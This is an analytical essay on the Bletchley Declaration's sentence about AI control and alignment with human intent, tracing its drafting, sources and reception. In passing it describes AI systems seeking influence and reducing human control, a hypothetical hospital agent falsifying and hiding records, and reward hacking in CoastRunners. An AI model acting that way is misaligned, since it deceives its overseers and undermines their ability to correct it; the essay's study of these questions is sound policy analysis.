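# "Alignment with human intent": the Bletchley Declaration's sentence on AI control

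## What does the sentence say?

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of twenty-eight countries and the European Union attended, as did executives from several AI companies. On the first day the governments agreed a joint statement, which the British government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration is a communiqué, which expresses a shared view but creates no legal duty, and its verbs ("affirm", "resolve", "encourage") fit that purpose. Michael Frank noted in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, that nine of the countries, including China, belonged to none of three existing forums for talks on AI (the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI). New Zealand joined the declaration on 23 October 2024.

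The declaration opens with everyday uses of AI in housing, jobs, schools and courts. Its fourth paragraph turns to the "frontier", meaning highly capable general-purpose models which "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from the week before, uses almost the same definition, with the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as the main examples at the time. The word "match" makes the declaration's definition broader than the one in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the July 2023 announcement of an industry body. That definition covered only models that exceed the best existing ones, which, read literally, would exclude every model already on the market. The declaration also includes narrow AI (systems for a single task or a few) that "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", such as models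 for bioengineering. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper from July 2023, had also based its definition on what models could do, because many safeguards have to be in place before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.

### The control sentence, part by part

In the next sentence, on control, the governments wrote that "substantial risks may arise" from "potential intentional misuse" or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The word "alignment" occurs nowhere else in the declaration, and the phrase "loss of control" does not occur at all.

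"Substantial" describes the size of the risk without giving a scale, and "may arise" makes the claim less certain. Elsewhere the governments used the plain present tense, writing that AI "also poses significant risks" in daily life and that particular safety risks "arise" at the frontier. "Potential" then hedges misuse a second time, which is odd because misuse was better documented than the control problem. According to the UK government's discussion paper, criminals were already using AI to run scams and steal logins. "Potential" could grammatically apply to the control problem as well, but on the more natural reading misuse is hedged twice and control only once. It seems unlikely that anyone intended this difference.

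The adjectives "intentional" and "unintended" sort the risks by what people meant to happen. A criminal who uses a model to write malware is an example of intentional misuse. An unintended issue of control arises when someone builds or runs a system in good faith and it does something nobody meant. This sorting leaves out *intended* issues of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that a system could undermine human control because someone designed or instructed it to. Some researchers hold that humanity ought to cede control to superior systems. Such cases could count as misuse, and the drafters might have treated them that way, but then misuse and control overlap, and the "or" between them misleadingly suggests that they are separate.

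The phrase "issues of control" leaves out who might lose control and what might take it. Officials were more direct elsewhere. The discussion paper has a section headed "Loss of control", which describes people handing more and more decisions to AI systems and, as a separate route, AI systems that "actively seek to increase their own influence". On the day the governments agreed the declaration, one of the summit's sessions was titled "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). The most likely explanation for the vaguer wording is that 29 parties can agree on "issues" more easily than on an account of who might lose control and to what.

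The vagueness has one merit, whether or not anyone planned it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. Because the phrase doesn't specify who or what takes control, it covers both that case and a system that seizes power.

The phrase "relating to" is also vague. A week before the summit, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) had listed alignment and control separately, warning of future systems that are "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". There are good reasons to separate them. A system that robustly pursues its developer's objectives will stay controllable, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), but a misaligned system may also stay under control if the safety measures around it are strong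 enough. Whether any measures would be strong enough for a very capable system is disputed. A failure of alignment therefore doesn't necessarily mean a failure of control, and the declaration leaves open how one leads to the other.

The next sentence attributes these issues "in part" to the fact that "those capabilities are not fully understood", which makes it difficult to foresee what a model will be able to do. This is an incomplete explanation of misalignment, because capabilities are what a system *can* do, whereas alignment concerns what it is disposed to do. The discussion paper had already made this distinction. According to the paper, to actively reduce human control, a system would need both the disposition and the capability, and how to stop systems from pursuing unintended goals was an unsolved research problem. The governments' reason covers only capability, though the words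 "in part" leave room for disposition. Frank's account of the summit lists "unexpected capabilities" and "rogue AI" as separate topics of discussion, but the declaration combines them.

### The text around it

The governments then named the areas that worried them most: cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. The British discussion paper treats all three mainly as misuse, and the declaration gives no example specific to the control problem.

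The strongest warning in the Bletchley Declaration also covers problems of control. The governments wrote that the models' most significant capabilities could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that this harm could be "either deliberate or unintentional". The phrase "either deliberate or unintentional" repeats the control sentence's pairing of intentional misuse with unintended issues of control, so the warning of catastrophe applies to accidents as well as attacks. A reader who saw only the control sentence, with its "issues" and its "may", would underestimate how serious a warning the governments endorsed.

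Three paragraphs later, the governments write that developers of unusually powerful AI systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of those systems. They encourage developers, and everyone else concerned, to be open about their plans to measure and mitigate harmful capabilities, in particular "to prevent misuse and issues of control". This passage doesn't mention alignment or human intent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also leaves them out of its summary of the declaration, which lists misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity. The governments therefore use "alignment with human intent" only when describing the risks, and not in the one place where they ask developers for something.

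The declaration's long list of matters that need attention in AI generally includes "appropriate human oversight", meaning people's ability to watch a system and step in, along with fairness, privacy and bias mitigation. The list comes before the control sentence, and nothing links oversight to that sentence or to frontier AI, even though oversight would seem the most direct remedy for a control problem.

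### Where the vocabulary came from

Researchers had been tying alignment to intent for at least five years. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He later called this "intent alignment", for example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The definition concerns the AI's motive, not its competence. In Christiano's example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it was trying to do what the employer wanted. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes the definition as attractive because such an agent errs by accident and not out of malice, which might rule out the most damaging behaviour. But nobody knows how to express mathematically what it means for an AI to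 be "trying".

Christiano had first described his subject as part of "the AI control problem", a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2018 he explained that the control problem is how to cope with the possibility that an AI has different preferences from its operator, and that alignment is one approach, which tries to prevent the difference from arising. Locking the system in a secure box would be another. Given this distinction, "issues of control relating to alignment" is less clumsy than it looks, because it refers to the part of the control problem that comes from a system having the wrong preferences.

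The other half of the wording, "human intent", was in the news four months before the summit. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date and four years to answer the question "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" Leike and Sutskever wrote that existing methods rely on people to supervise models, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They wanted breakthroughs to "steer and control" such systems, and they listed misuse separately, among the problems for other work at the company. The declaration also separates misuse from control, in much the same words.

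The resemblance does not prove borrowing, and the links are circumstantial. Christiano was one of eight outside experts who commented on the British discussion paper, and Frank drew on OpenAI's post to explain what the delegates meant by rogue AI. The people advising governments shared a vocabulary, which explains the resemblance well enough.

The drafters used only part of this vocabulary. The discussion paper's glossary defines alignment by "human values and intentions", but the declaration, whose wording had changed since an October draft, keeps only intent. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) explains why the difference matters. A system aligned with *instructions* does what its user tells it to do, just as King Midas got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. A system aligned with *intentions* grasps what the user meant, and would not have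 turned Midas's food to gold. But intentions can themselves be misinformed, irrational or cruel. A system aligned with *values* does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that, which raises the question of whose morality to use. Gabriel thought there might be reasons to limit the role of intentions however well an AI follows them. Intent was presumably easier for the United States, China and Saudi Arabia to all accept, since it commits nobody to a view of what is good.

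### What the phrase covers

Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI agent to shorten a waiting list. The manager wants it to strike off everyone who has missed two appointments, believing that these people no longer need treatment. The agent understands this perfectly and does it. Some of the patients had missed their appointments because they were too ill to travel, and they now lose their place. The agent followed human intent throughout, so there is no alignment problem in the declaration's sense. There is no misuse either, at least in the ordinary sense of the word, since the manager acted in good faith. The harm falls between the two halves of the sentence. (Had the manager wanted to get rid of patients from some disliked group, the agent would have been just as obedient, and the first half of the sentence would apply.)

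Suppose the manager wants more patients treated, and the agent finds it can shorten the list faster by marking untreated patients as treated. This departs from what the manager meant, and it is the kind of failure the control phrase describes. Gabriel gives a real example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Misalignment alone does not create an issue of *control*, because a manager who notices the false entries and reverses them has kept control. If the agent conceals the entries, or the hospital can no longer run the list without it, control is in doubt as well.

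### Whose intent?

"Human intent" could mean the intent of the hospital's manager, its patients, or the company that built the agent. The research literature used to be more specific. In a 2018 paper that Gabriel quotes, Leike and colleagues asked how to create agents that behave in accordance with "the user's intentions". The later OpenAI announcement, which Leike co-wrote, used "human" instead of "the user's".

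This makes a practical difference whenever people want different things. Users sometimes jailbreak a model, wording their requests to trick it into producing harmful text against its developer's wishes. The model acts in accordance with some human's intent whether it refuses, as the developer wants, or complies, as the user wants. The *International AI Safety Report* avoids the problem by calling a system misaligned when it conflicts with the intentions of *both* its developers and its users, but this leaves open the cases where the two disagree. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that close alignment with developers can also mean less control for users. A system can affect people who are neither its developers nor its users, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider the user alone or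 find ways to count these people too.

Scientists have not settled the matter since. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that alignment has many definitions, some of them incompatible, and that much current research works with "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", which again does not specify whose intention counts. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) denies that human intentions and values supply any unique, fixed target. It would be unfair to expect governments to have resolved this at a two-day summit, but they could have written "their developers' intent" or "their users' intent" and did not. The declaration's opening lines call for AI that is "human-centric" and "for the good of all", which might point to humanity as a whole. But those phrases describe whom AI should benefit, and the declaration does not say whose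 intent a system should follow when people disagree.

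## How did the wording change before the summit?

Three versions of the passage on control survive from the weeks before the summit. The earliest is in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the meeting that the UK government published on 25 September. It names misuse and "loss of control" as the two main subjects. The government revised the page until 31 October, but the update log mentions only attendees, events and a changed date, so the wording on risk probably did not change.

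The next version was a draft communiqué dated 16 October, which went to the summit's attendees. Bloomberg saw a copy, and Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted from it three days later in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. The last version is the declaration itself.

| | Introduction, 25 September | Draft, 16 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the risk | "loss of control risks" | "issues of control" | "unintended issues of control" |
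| What it involves | systems that people want "aligned with our values and intentions" | systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "alignment with human intent" |
| Rank and certainty | one of two main subjects; risks that "could emerge" | "The most significant of these risks arise" | "Substantial risks may arise" |
| Capabilities behind the risk | "most potentially dangerous" | "most dangerous" | "most significant" |
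| Worst harm | "significant harm, including the loss of life" (from misuse) | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |

Bloomberg published only extracts from the draft, so a word missing from them may have stood elsewhere in it.

### From an AI that seeks influence to "human intent"

The September sentence describes advanced systems that "we would seek to be aligned" with certain values and intentions, but readers have to infer that the danger is misalignment. Unlike the entry on misuse, which gives examples such as biological and cyber attacks, the entry on loss of control gives none. The loose connection between control and alignment in the final text therefore goes back to the first version.

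The draft filled this gap by describing issues of control as cases where AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". It no longer used the word "loss", but it was the most explicit of the three versions because it specified what might act, what it might seek and who would have less control as a result.

British officials probably wrote the clause, because it closely matches the account of influence-seeking systems in their discussion paper. The paper came out in the last week of October, after the draft. On the page introducing it, the UK government listed loss of control among the main dangers, along with misuse and social harms, while noting that the paper did not represent government policy. The government was still using the blunter language when the declaration was almost finished.

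By 1 November, the phrase "relating to alignment with human intent" had replaced the draft's reference to a system that seeks influence. To endorse the draft, a government would have had to accept that AI systems may pursue something like aims of their own, a contentious claim in 2023. Even a government that found talk of power-seeking machines far-fetched could agree to the final wording, because computer programs have always been prone to doing things people did not intend. The final wording is also broader, since the draft's clause did not cover people gradually handing their decisions over to AI.

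The word "unintended" was new as well. The draft already called misuse "intentional" and described catastrophic harm as "either deliberate or unintentional", so the drafters may have wanted the control sentence to match. "Unintended" would have been puzzling alongside the draft's mention of a system that seeks influence, because such a system would in some sense intend the loss of control. With that mention gone, the sentence referred only to human intentions.

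The word "values", by contrast, was dropped. In September the officials wrote of "our values and intentions", and earlier in the same document they warned that AI could "undermine our values". The extracts from the October draft mention neither values nor intentions. The declaration brought back intentions, as "human intent", but doesn't use the word "values" anywhere. If the extracts are representative, "values" had already been cut from the control sentence by 16 October, before the last round of changes.

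### Softer causes, the same catastrophe

In the draft, misuse and issues of control were "the most significant" of the risks at the frontier, and these risks "arise". In the declaration, the risks are "substantial" and "may arise". The loss of "most" matters more than the addition of "may", although the "may" gets more attention. The draft ranked misuse and control above every other risk from frontier AI, while "substantial" does not rank them. The "may" only restores the caution of the September text, in which risks "could emerge".

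This fits a wider change in scope. In September, the British government had said that misinformation, bias and mass automation were best left to other international forums and national governments. But the declaration covers disinformation and calls bias mitigation, among other matters, "critically important". In *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, Perrigo (2023) reports that Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, said the summit's scope seemed to have shifted late in the process to include nearer-term risks, and that she welcomed the shift.

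The word "dangerous" describes capabilities four times in Bloomberg's extracts but never appears in the declaration. The UK government's published text has "potentially harmful" in two of the four places, "capabilities that cause harm" in another, and "most significant capabilities" in the sentence on catastrophe. The replacement of all four suggests that somebody decided against the word. In most places the meaning barely changes, but "significant" is a poor substitute for "dangerous". A model's most significant capabilities presumably also include helping to design new medicines, and the sentence no longer distinguishes that from helping to design a pathogen.

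The final text also says that AI "should", rather than "must", be safe and human-centric, and it calls for "appropriate" rather than "clear" evaluation metrics. The change to "should" removed no duty, because the declaration is non-binding, but "appropriate" gives each government more room to decide what counts as a good enough test.

Some changes made the wording stronger. The draft added the word "catastrophic", which is not in the September introduction, and the declaration kept it. The declaration also describes the harm as "serious" instead of "significant", perhaps because the drafters had used "significant" for the capabilities and needed another word. "Safe", which had been one adjective in a list, got its own phrase, "in a manner that is safe". The draft made developers responsible for the safety of their "capabilities", and the declaration makes them responsible for the safety of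 whole systems. The governments were willing to say that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe, and their wording became vaguer only about how this might happen.

### The talks

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, opened formal preparations in early September. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had appointed two representatives to talk to other governments and the leading AI companies. They were Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford, and Matt Clifford, who ran an investment firm for technology start-ups and worked on the summit for about ten weeks.

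Clifford gave the fullest participant's account of the talks in *Matt Clifford*, a March 2024 interview with ChinaTalk. The British government had decided early that a conversation about governing AI would not be credible without at least inviting China, although not everyone in Sunak's party agreed. Clifford and some of the summit team travelled to Beijing to meet officials, companies and academics, and found themselves "pushing on an open door". At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, the hosts' presentation on risk covered AI systems that copy themselves without human help, as well as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Clifford was struck by how closely the list matched what one might read on a Western forum about AI risk.

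China nevertheless accepted the invitation late. Huanqiu's *首个全球性AI声明* ("The first global AI statement"), a Chinese news report of 2 November, cites Reuters as saying that Beijing had accepted only the week before. The organisers were aiming for final wording around the same time, by 25 October, but it is unclear whether they met this date. An anonymous source had told Milligan and Deutsch that the British government was already close to a final version on 19 October, though the many differences between the draft and the declaration show that there was still work to do.

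Milligan and Deutsch also reported that the European Commission was pressing for a process of international collaboration on frontier AI safety. It wanted any agreed approach to be in line with the EU's own AI legislation, including a focus on cyber-attacks and the possibility of advanced systems losing control. The declaration's references to "risk-based policies" and "applicable legal frameworks" would have suited the Commission, but also any government that wanted to keep its own rules.

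The British government announced the declaration as the summit opened, so the delegates at Bletchley Park did not draft it. The changes after the October draft were all made within sixteen days, in exchanges that nobody has published. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that "summit" may have been the wrong word, because to Europeans it suggests exhausted leaders arguing over a binding text until four in the morning, and Bletchley was closer to a conference. He found the declaration "relatively thin on detail" and thought the people in the room fundamentally disagreed about what the danger was.

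### What Clifford told Parliament

On 8 November, two days before his appointment ended, Clifford answered questions from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The chair, Greg Clark, asked which parts of the communiqué or the summit's discussions had been hardest to agree on. Clifford declined to discuss the content of the negotiations, "for obvious reasons", but named three matters that remained open.

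One disagreement was over open-source AI, where a developer releases the whole model for anyone to use and adapt. Supporters value the transparency and do not want a few American companies to control the technology, while opponents point out that nobody can take back a dangerous model after its release. Clifford said the subject had come up in the communiqué and in the discussions. The declaration does not mention it, which suggests that the governments dealt with the disagreement by leaving the subject out.

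Clifford also said that views varied widely on whether bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects count as safety issues. The remaining question was about what he called "AI takers and AI makers". Only a few companies, based in the United States, London and China, could afford to train the largest models, and many delegates wanted to know what that meant for the global south.

None of these matters concerns control or alignment. This is only weak evidence that the control phrase caused little trouble, because Clifford was choosing what to disclose. He said that what counts as frontier AI had been "a contentious issue" before the process began, yet the core of the British definition from September appears word for word in the declaration. The British description of losing control changed more during the negotiations.

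While explaining the value of including China, Clifford told the committee that "we obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". When the MP Dawn Butler asked whether the declaration was binding, Clifford confirmed that it was a communiqué and not a treaty.

Clifford later defended this thinness in the ChinaTalk interview. The British had wanted a global agreement, which they always expected to be thin, and a much thicker one among Western countries. He thought autumn 2023 was a favourable moment because China felt behind in AI and so had a reason to talk. By the following spring Chinese confidence had recovered, and he doubted that even the Bletchley text would still have been possible. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, objected that Bletchley had been an easy case because it is not hard to get people to say that a new technology is important, and Clifford accepted this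 as a fair point.

### Who asked for the changes?

No participant appears to have said publicly who asked for which words. The governments' statements and actions at the time support some guesses, which are stronger for some changes than for others.

Some evidence suggests that the United States helped to remove the ranking that put misuse and control first. In a video published with Perrigo's article, an American speaker, apparently Vice President Kamala Harris, says that part of the US role in the meetings had been to require some appreciation of "the full spectrum of risk". An American official also told Bloomberg that the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit (*Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety*, 2023). But the speaker may have meant the meetings at the summit, after the text was finished, and other governments could have wanted the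 same change.

It is harder to explain why the reference to AI that seeks influence was removed. The European Commission is unlikely to have asked for the cut if it wanted the agreed approach to cover advanced systems and loss of control. China may have objected, since Clifford connected the high-level wording with its presence, but the researchers he met in Beijing were happy to discuss AI systems that copy themselves, which is hardly a milder idea than the one in the draft. Those researchers did not speak for the Chinese foreign ministry, though, and officials may object to a sentence in a joint statement that they would accept in conversation. It is also possible that no government objected, and that the British shortened the sentence because they expected an objection.

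An official Chinese translation might show how Beijing understood the phrase, but none seems to be public. The Huanqiu report translates the declaration's definition of frontier AI but skips the control sentence. A later article in the state-run Global Times, *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?* (Cui and Chen, 2023), includes the sentence but omits alignment with human intent, describing the two risks as "conscious misuse" and "unconscious control" (无意识控制). Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper that "unconscious control" refers to AI hallucination, in which a model trained on flawed data produces false statements that people believe. This is very different from a system that seeks to reduce human control. Yao also said that developers should pursue "value alignment" from the start, a term that the declaration had left out.

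## How was it read, and was it the first of its kind?

### The hosts' explanations

Within a week of the summit, the British hosts had given two different answers about whose intentions a system should follow. Clifford gave one of them to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, when Greg Clark asked him how the summit's organisers had defined safety. He said it meant two things. The first was what powerful systems can do and who has access to them. The second was how far the actions a system takes in response to a user's input "align with the intentions of the user".

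Clifford presented access and alignment as answers to two dangers he had just described. The first was that some people would use powerful systems to hurt others. The second was the "more catastrophic risks" of putting more and more of society and the economy under AI's control, so he was thinking of people gradually handing decisions over to AI.

"The user" is an awkward choice, though. A chatbot that always followed its user's intentions would help a terrorist as readily as a nurse, so the better a system does on alignment in Clifford's sense, the more important it is to restrict who can use it. The word also fits the handover badly, because if a ministry runs its benefits system with AI, most of the people affected will not be its users.

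The other answer is in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the chairs' summaries of the first day's roundtables. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the session on loss of control. According to its summary, future systems might "consider actions that their developers would not anticipate or intend". The summary of another session, on unexpected leaps in capability, also refers to what a system's "creators" predicted or intended. Whether a jailbroken model counts as misaligned depends on which of the two answers is used.

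Teo's session also produced the frankest official account of the control problem at Bletchley Park. Its participants thought that current AI systems were relatively easy to control because they needed human prompting, generally failed to plan over time towards a goal, and had few ways to act in the real world. They expected future models to improve in all these respects. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that by December 2026 AI agents were working through long, multi-step tasks with growing autonomy, and that several properties that let monitors catch them misbehaving were weakening.

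According to the summary, current models posed no existential risk, and it was unclear whether anyone could ever develop systems that would substantially evade human control. But there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". That list appears word for word in the British government's Annex A from the week before, so at least some of the summary probably reflects what officials had already written, not only what people said in the room.

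The participants also considered whether governments might restrict some aspects of frontier development in the near term, or "potentially even" pause them, although they thought this would work only if governments could stop bad actors from getting around the rules. The declaration contains no such proposal. The British government published the summaries as chair of the summit and noted that they were not a statement of its own policy. No other government had to agree to them, which probably explains much of the difference in tone between the summaries and the declaration.

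The UK government was just as open in its statement on the whole event, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It wrote that participants had found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing", and it counted loss of control among "the most extreme risks of all". The participants' proposals included an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure, and standards for how often a machine may "fail or surprise". An off-switch is a means of control that doesn't depend on alignment, since it is meant to stop a system whatever that system is trying to do. The summary therefore treats control as a problem in its own right, whereas the declaration ties it to alignment when describing the risks and mentions it separately only in its request that developers be open about their plans.

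Julia Lopez, a Conservative MP, left out the alignment half of the phrase in a summary she published the next day, which refers readers to the government's own announcement. In her version, the risks come from misuse or "unintended issues of control of frontier AI". Omitting the reference to intent removes the only hint that the problem might lie in what a system is disposed to do. Readers could even take the phrase to be about which companies or countries control the technology.

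### Rogue AI or a faulty product

Frank's CSIS commentary gave the most dramatic reading of the summit's discussion of control. He placed the discussion under the heading of "rogue AI" and described systems that "autonomously develop goals or sub-goals that are misaligned with human instruction". The control phrase doesn't mention goals, so it is compatible with this reading but doesn't require it. Frank also made the outcome sound firmer than it was by writing that the delegates had "resolved to define" a set of decisions that people should not hand to AI. The roundtable summary records only the opinion that such decisions exist, and that society should work out how to avoid relying on AI too much.

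Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI, took a much more commercial view in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*. He argued that "alignment is a capability", because an AI that is likely to act against its users' interests is unusable and so unprofitable. This gives companies a reason to work on the problem without waiting for a law. He also saw today's harms as a preview of the long-term risks, since both come from systems that deviate from what people want in unexpected ways. That view fits the declaration's word "unintended" well.

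The commercial argument works only for failures that customers can notice. An AI agent that marked untreated patients as treated, and hid this, would look like an excellent product until somebody checked. Armstrong also moved from "users' interests" to "what we want" to "human values" within a few sentences. These can conflict, and the governments chose a fourth term, "intent".

Such slippage is common, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, saw a more general problem behind it. He welcomed the declaration, but wrote in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) that "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined". He was writing about the tests that governments wanted developers to run. He noted that it is exceptionally hard to guarantee the safety of systems that can take a broad range of actions in open-ended environments, and he wanted governments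 and companies to fund outside experts to improve the tests. His point also applies to the control sentence itself. The governments had named a risk that they could not yet measure, because no test can establish that a system is aligned if nobody agrees on what alignment is.

People who feared an AI takeover were on the whole pleased with the declaration. On the online forum of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on catastrophic risks, one commenter on the post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* quoted the control phrase and graded the wording "maybe B+". The commenter found it slightly better than expected, although it "stops short of mentioning or directly alluding to AI takeover" or to human extinction. Neither "takeover" nor "extinction" appears in the declaration. But the governments did write that catastrophic harm could be unintentional, and a takeover would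 be unintentional from the point of view of whoever built the system, so readers who already had the idea could find it in the text.

Another commenter on the same page, writing about Australia, gave a better reason for thinking the words mattered. Ed Husic, the minister who represented Australia at the summit, had dismissed concerns about catastrophic risk in a newspaper article in June 2023. In August, a senior adviser to his department compared regulating the risks of advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning regulations for a colony on Mars. Less than three months later, Australia agreed to a text containing the word "catastrophic". The commenter hoped that local campaigners had helped to change the government's mind. The wording may also have been mild enough for the government to accept without changing its mind much. Husic is not known to have said anything about the control phrase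 that would show which explanation is right.

Journalists who were less invested in the subject tended to pass over the phrase. In *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, David Meyer of *Fortune* (2023) quoted half of it, writing that the communiqué "talks about the importance of 'alignment with human intent'". The governments wrote that substantial risks may arise from problems with alignment. They did not call alignment important, so Meyer's wording turns a risk into an aim. He also contrasted the declaration's concern for the immediate effects of AI with "more arcane fears" about a rogue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. He didn't connect those fears with the phrase he had quoted.

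ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* lists cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as "three key areas of risk" and leaves out control. These three are the domains in which the governments were especially worried about misuse and control problems, so the list omits what might go wrong in them. The mistake is easy to make because the declaration gives no example of a control problem.

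### Critics of the focus on the frontier

Two professors in the Science Media Centre's collection read the declaration in opposite ways. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought it focused more on distant risks from AGI than on deepfakes, elections and biased outputs, which he considered more urgent. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London was glad the focus had shifted away from "science fiction inspired existential risks".

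Cohn seems closer to the truth about the declaration's emphasis, and Faisal about its vocabulary. The agenda for joint work at the end of the declaration concerns only frontier AI, which supports Cohn. But the declaration never mentions AGI, and its definition of the frontier begins with models that already existed in 2023. Faisal was right that the governments avoided the word "existential", though "catastrophic" is not much weaker.

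In the same collection, Elena Simperl of King's College London objected to the emphasis on frontier models when powerful AI systems of the past ten years were "already doing real harms". The control sentence is open to this objection because it concerns only frontier systems. It would not cover a ten-year-old welfare algorithm, for example, even if the algorithm did something nobody intended, with terrible results.

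David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty International went further in PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*. They feared that the declaration paid "mere lip service" to human rights because it doesn't refer to governments' obligations under existing international law. They were right that it cites no treaty or duty, though the governments welcomed efforts to protect human rights and recognised that this protection "needs to be addressed". Nolan and Maryam also wrote that the summit had given a platform to talk of a "Terminator-style" rise of the machines, a description that fits the publicity better than the declaration.

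Their examples suggest a stronger argument than the one they made. They mention AI tools that threaten the right to social security and facial recognition that threatens the right to protest. In many such cases, the system does what the agency that bought it intends. Police who use facial recognition to identify demonstrators fully control a system that follows human intent. The control phrase would not cover this harm even if it applied to every AI system in use, because the problem is the intent itself. The word "misuse" might cover it, but the governments were unlikely to describe their own policing as misuse.

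Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made a related point at the American embassy on the first day of the summit. Frank quotes her asking whether it is not "existential for him" when an elderly man loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. A faulty algorithm presumably does something its operator did not intend, so her case, unlike Amnesty's, is a failure of alignment in the declaration's sense, and only the restriction to frontier AI excludes it. The summary of the roundtable on integrating AI into society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, also describes known risks of frontier AI to society as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The governments kept the word "existential" out of the declaration, but the summit's other papers use it both for the end of humanity and for damage to its institutions.

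The hosts had a reply to these critics. According to the chair's summary, participants noted that work on frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms. Clifford told the committee that he rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks because twelve months is a long time in AI. He counted bias, electoral interference and misinformation as safety issues, and pointed out that the roundtables had covered them.

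This is a good answer to the claim that the two kinds of work are incompatible, but the critics mainly complained about attention and access. Frank reports that most of the civil society organisations in town met separately at the British Library because they were not on the guest list. Nolan and Maryam write that no human rights groups were present. The declaration's agenda covers only frontier AI, which supports the critics' complaint about attention.

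### The charge of platitudes

The harshest judgement of the declaration came in *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank. The article calls the declaration "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". It says the declaration makes only one commitment, to "work together in an inclusive manner", and does not advance on earlier texts by UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and the OECD.

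The article's count of commitments is wrong. The governments used the verb "resolve" four times. In two of the passages the article overlooks, they resolved to intensify their cooperation on frontier AI risks and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. But none of the four commitments comes with a deadline or a budget, so the correction does little to strengthen the declaration. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford reached a similar conclusion in the Science Media Centre's collection. He saw principles without a roadmap, and he thought "encouraging" developers to be transparent pointed to voluntary regulation, which he considered very likely to be insufficient.

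"Commonplace" is a less fair description of the control sentence. Researchers had made similar statements for years, but governments had not, and an Australian minister had dismissed the worry five months before the declaration. Whether the sentence went further than earlier international texts depends on what those texts contain.

### The claim to be first

British officials made broad claims that the declaration was a first. Clifford called it "the first shared statement" on what frontier AI is, what its risks are and how countries might work together to reduce them. He added that the United States and China had both signed, "for the first time". Lopez's summary used the phrase "world-first agreement", which the Global Times (2023) later repeated in quotation marks. None of them claimed specifically that it was the first agreement between governments to name problems of control or alignment.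 That narrower claim is more interesting here and easier to defend.

Earlier agreements contradict the broad versions of the claim that the declaration was the first of its kind. In May 2019, 42 countries agreed a recommendation on AI at the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* quotes its requirement that AI systems be "robust, safe and secure throughout their life cycle", and notes that the United States signed but China did not. In June, the G20 (2019), to which both countries belong, adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The United States and China had therefore endorsed a shared text on trustworthy AI more than four years before Bletchley. Clifford's "for the first time" is true only if he meant frontier AI, which he probably did.

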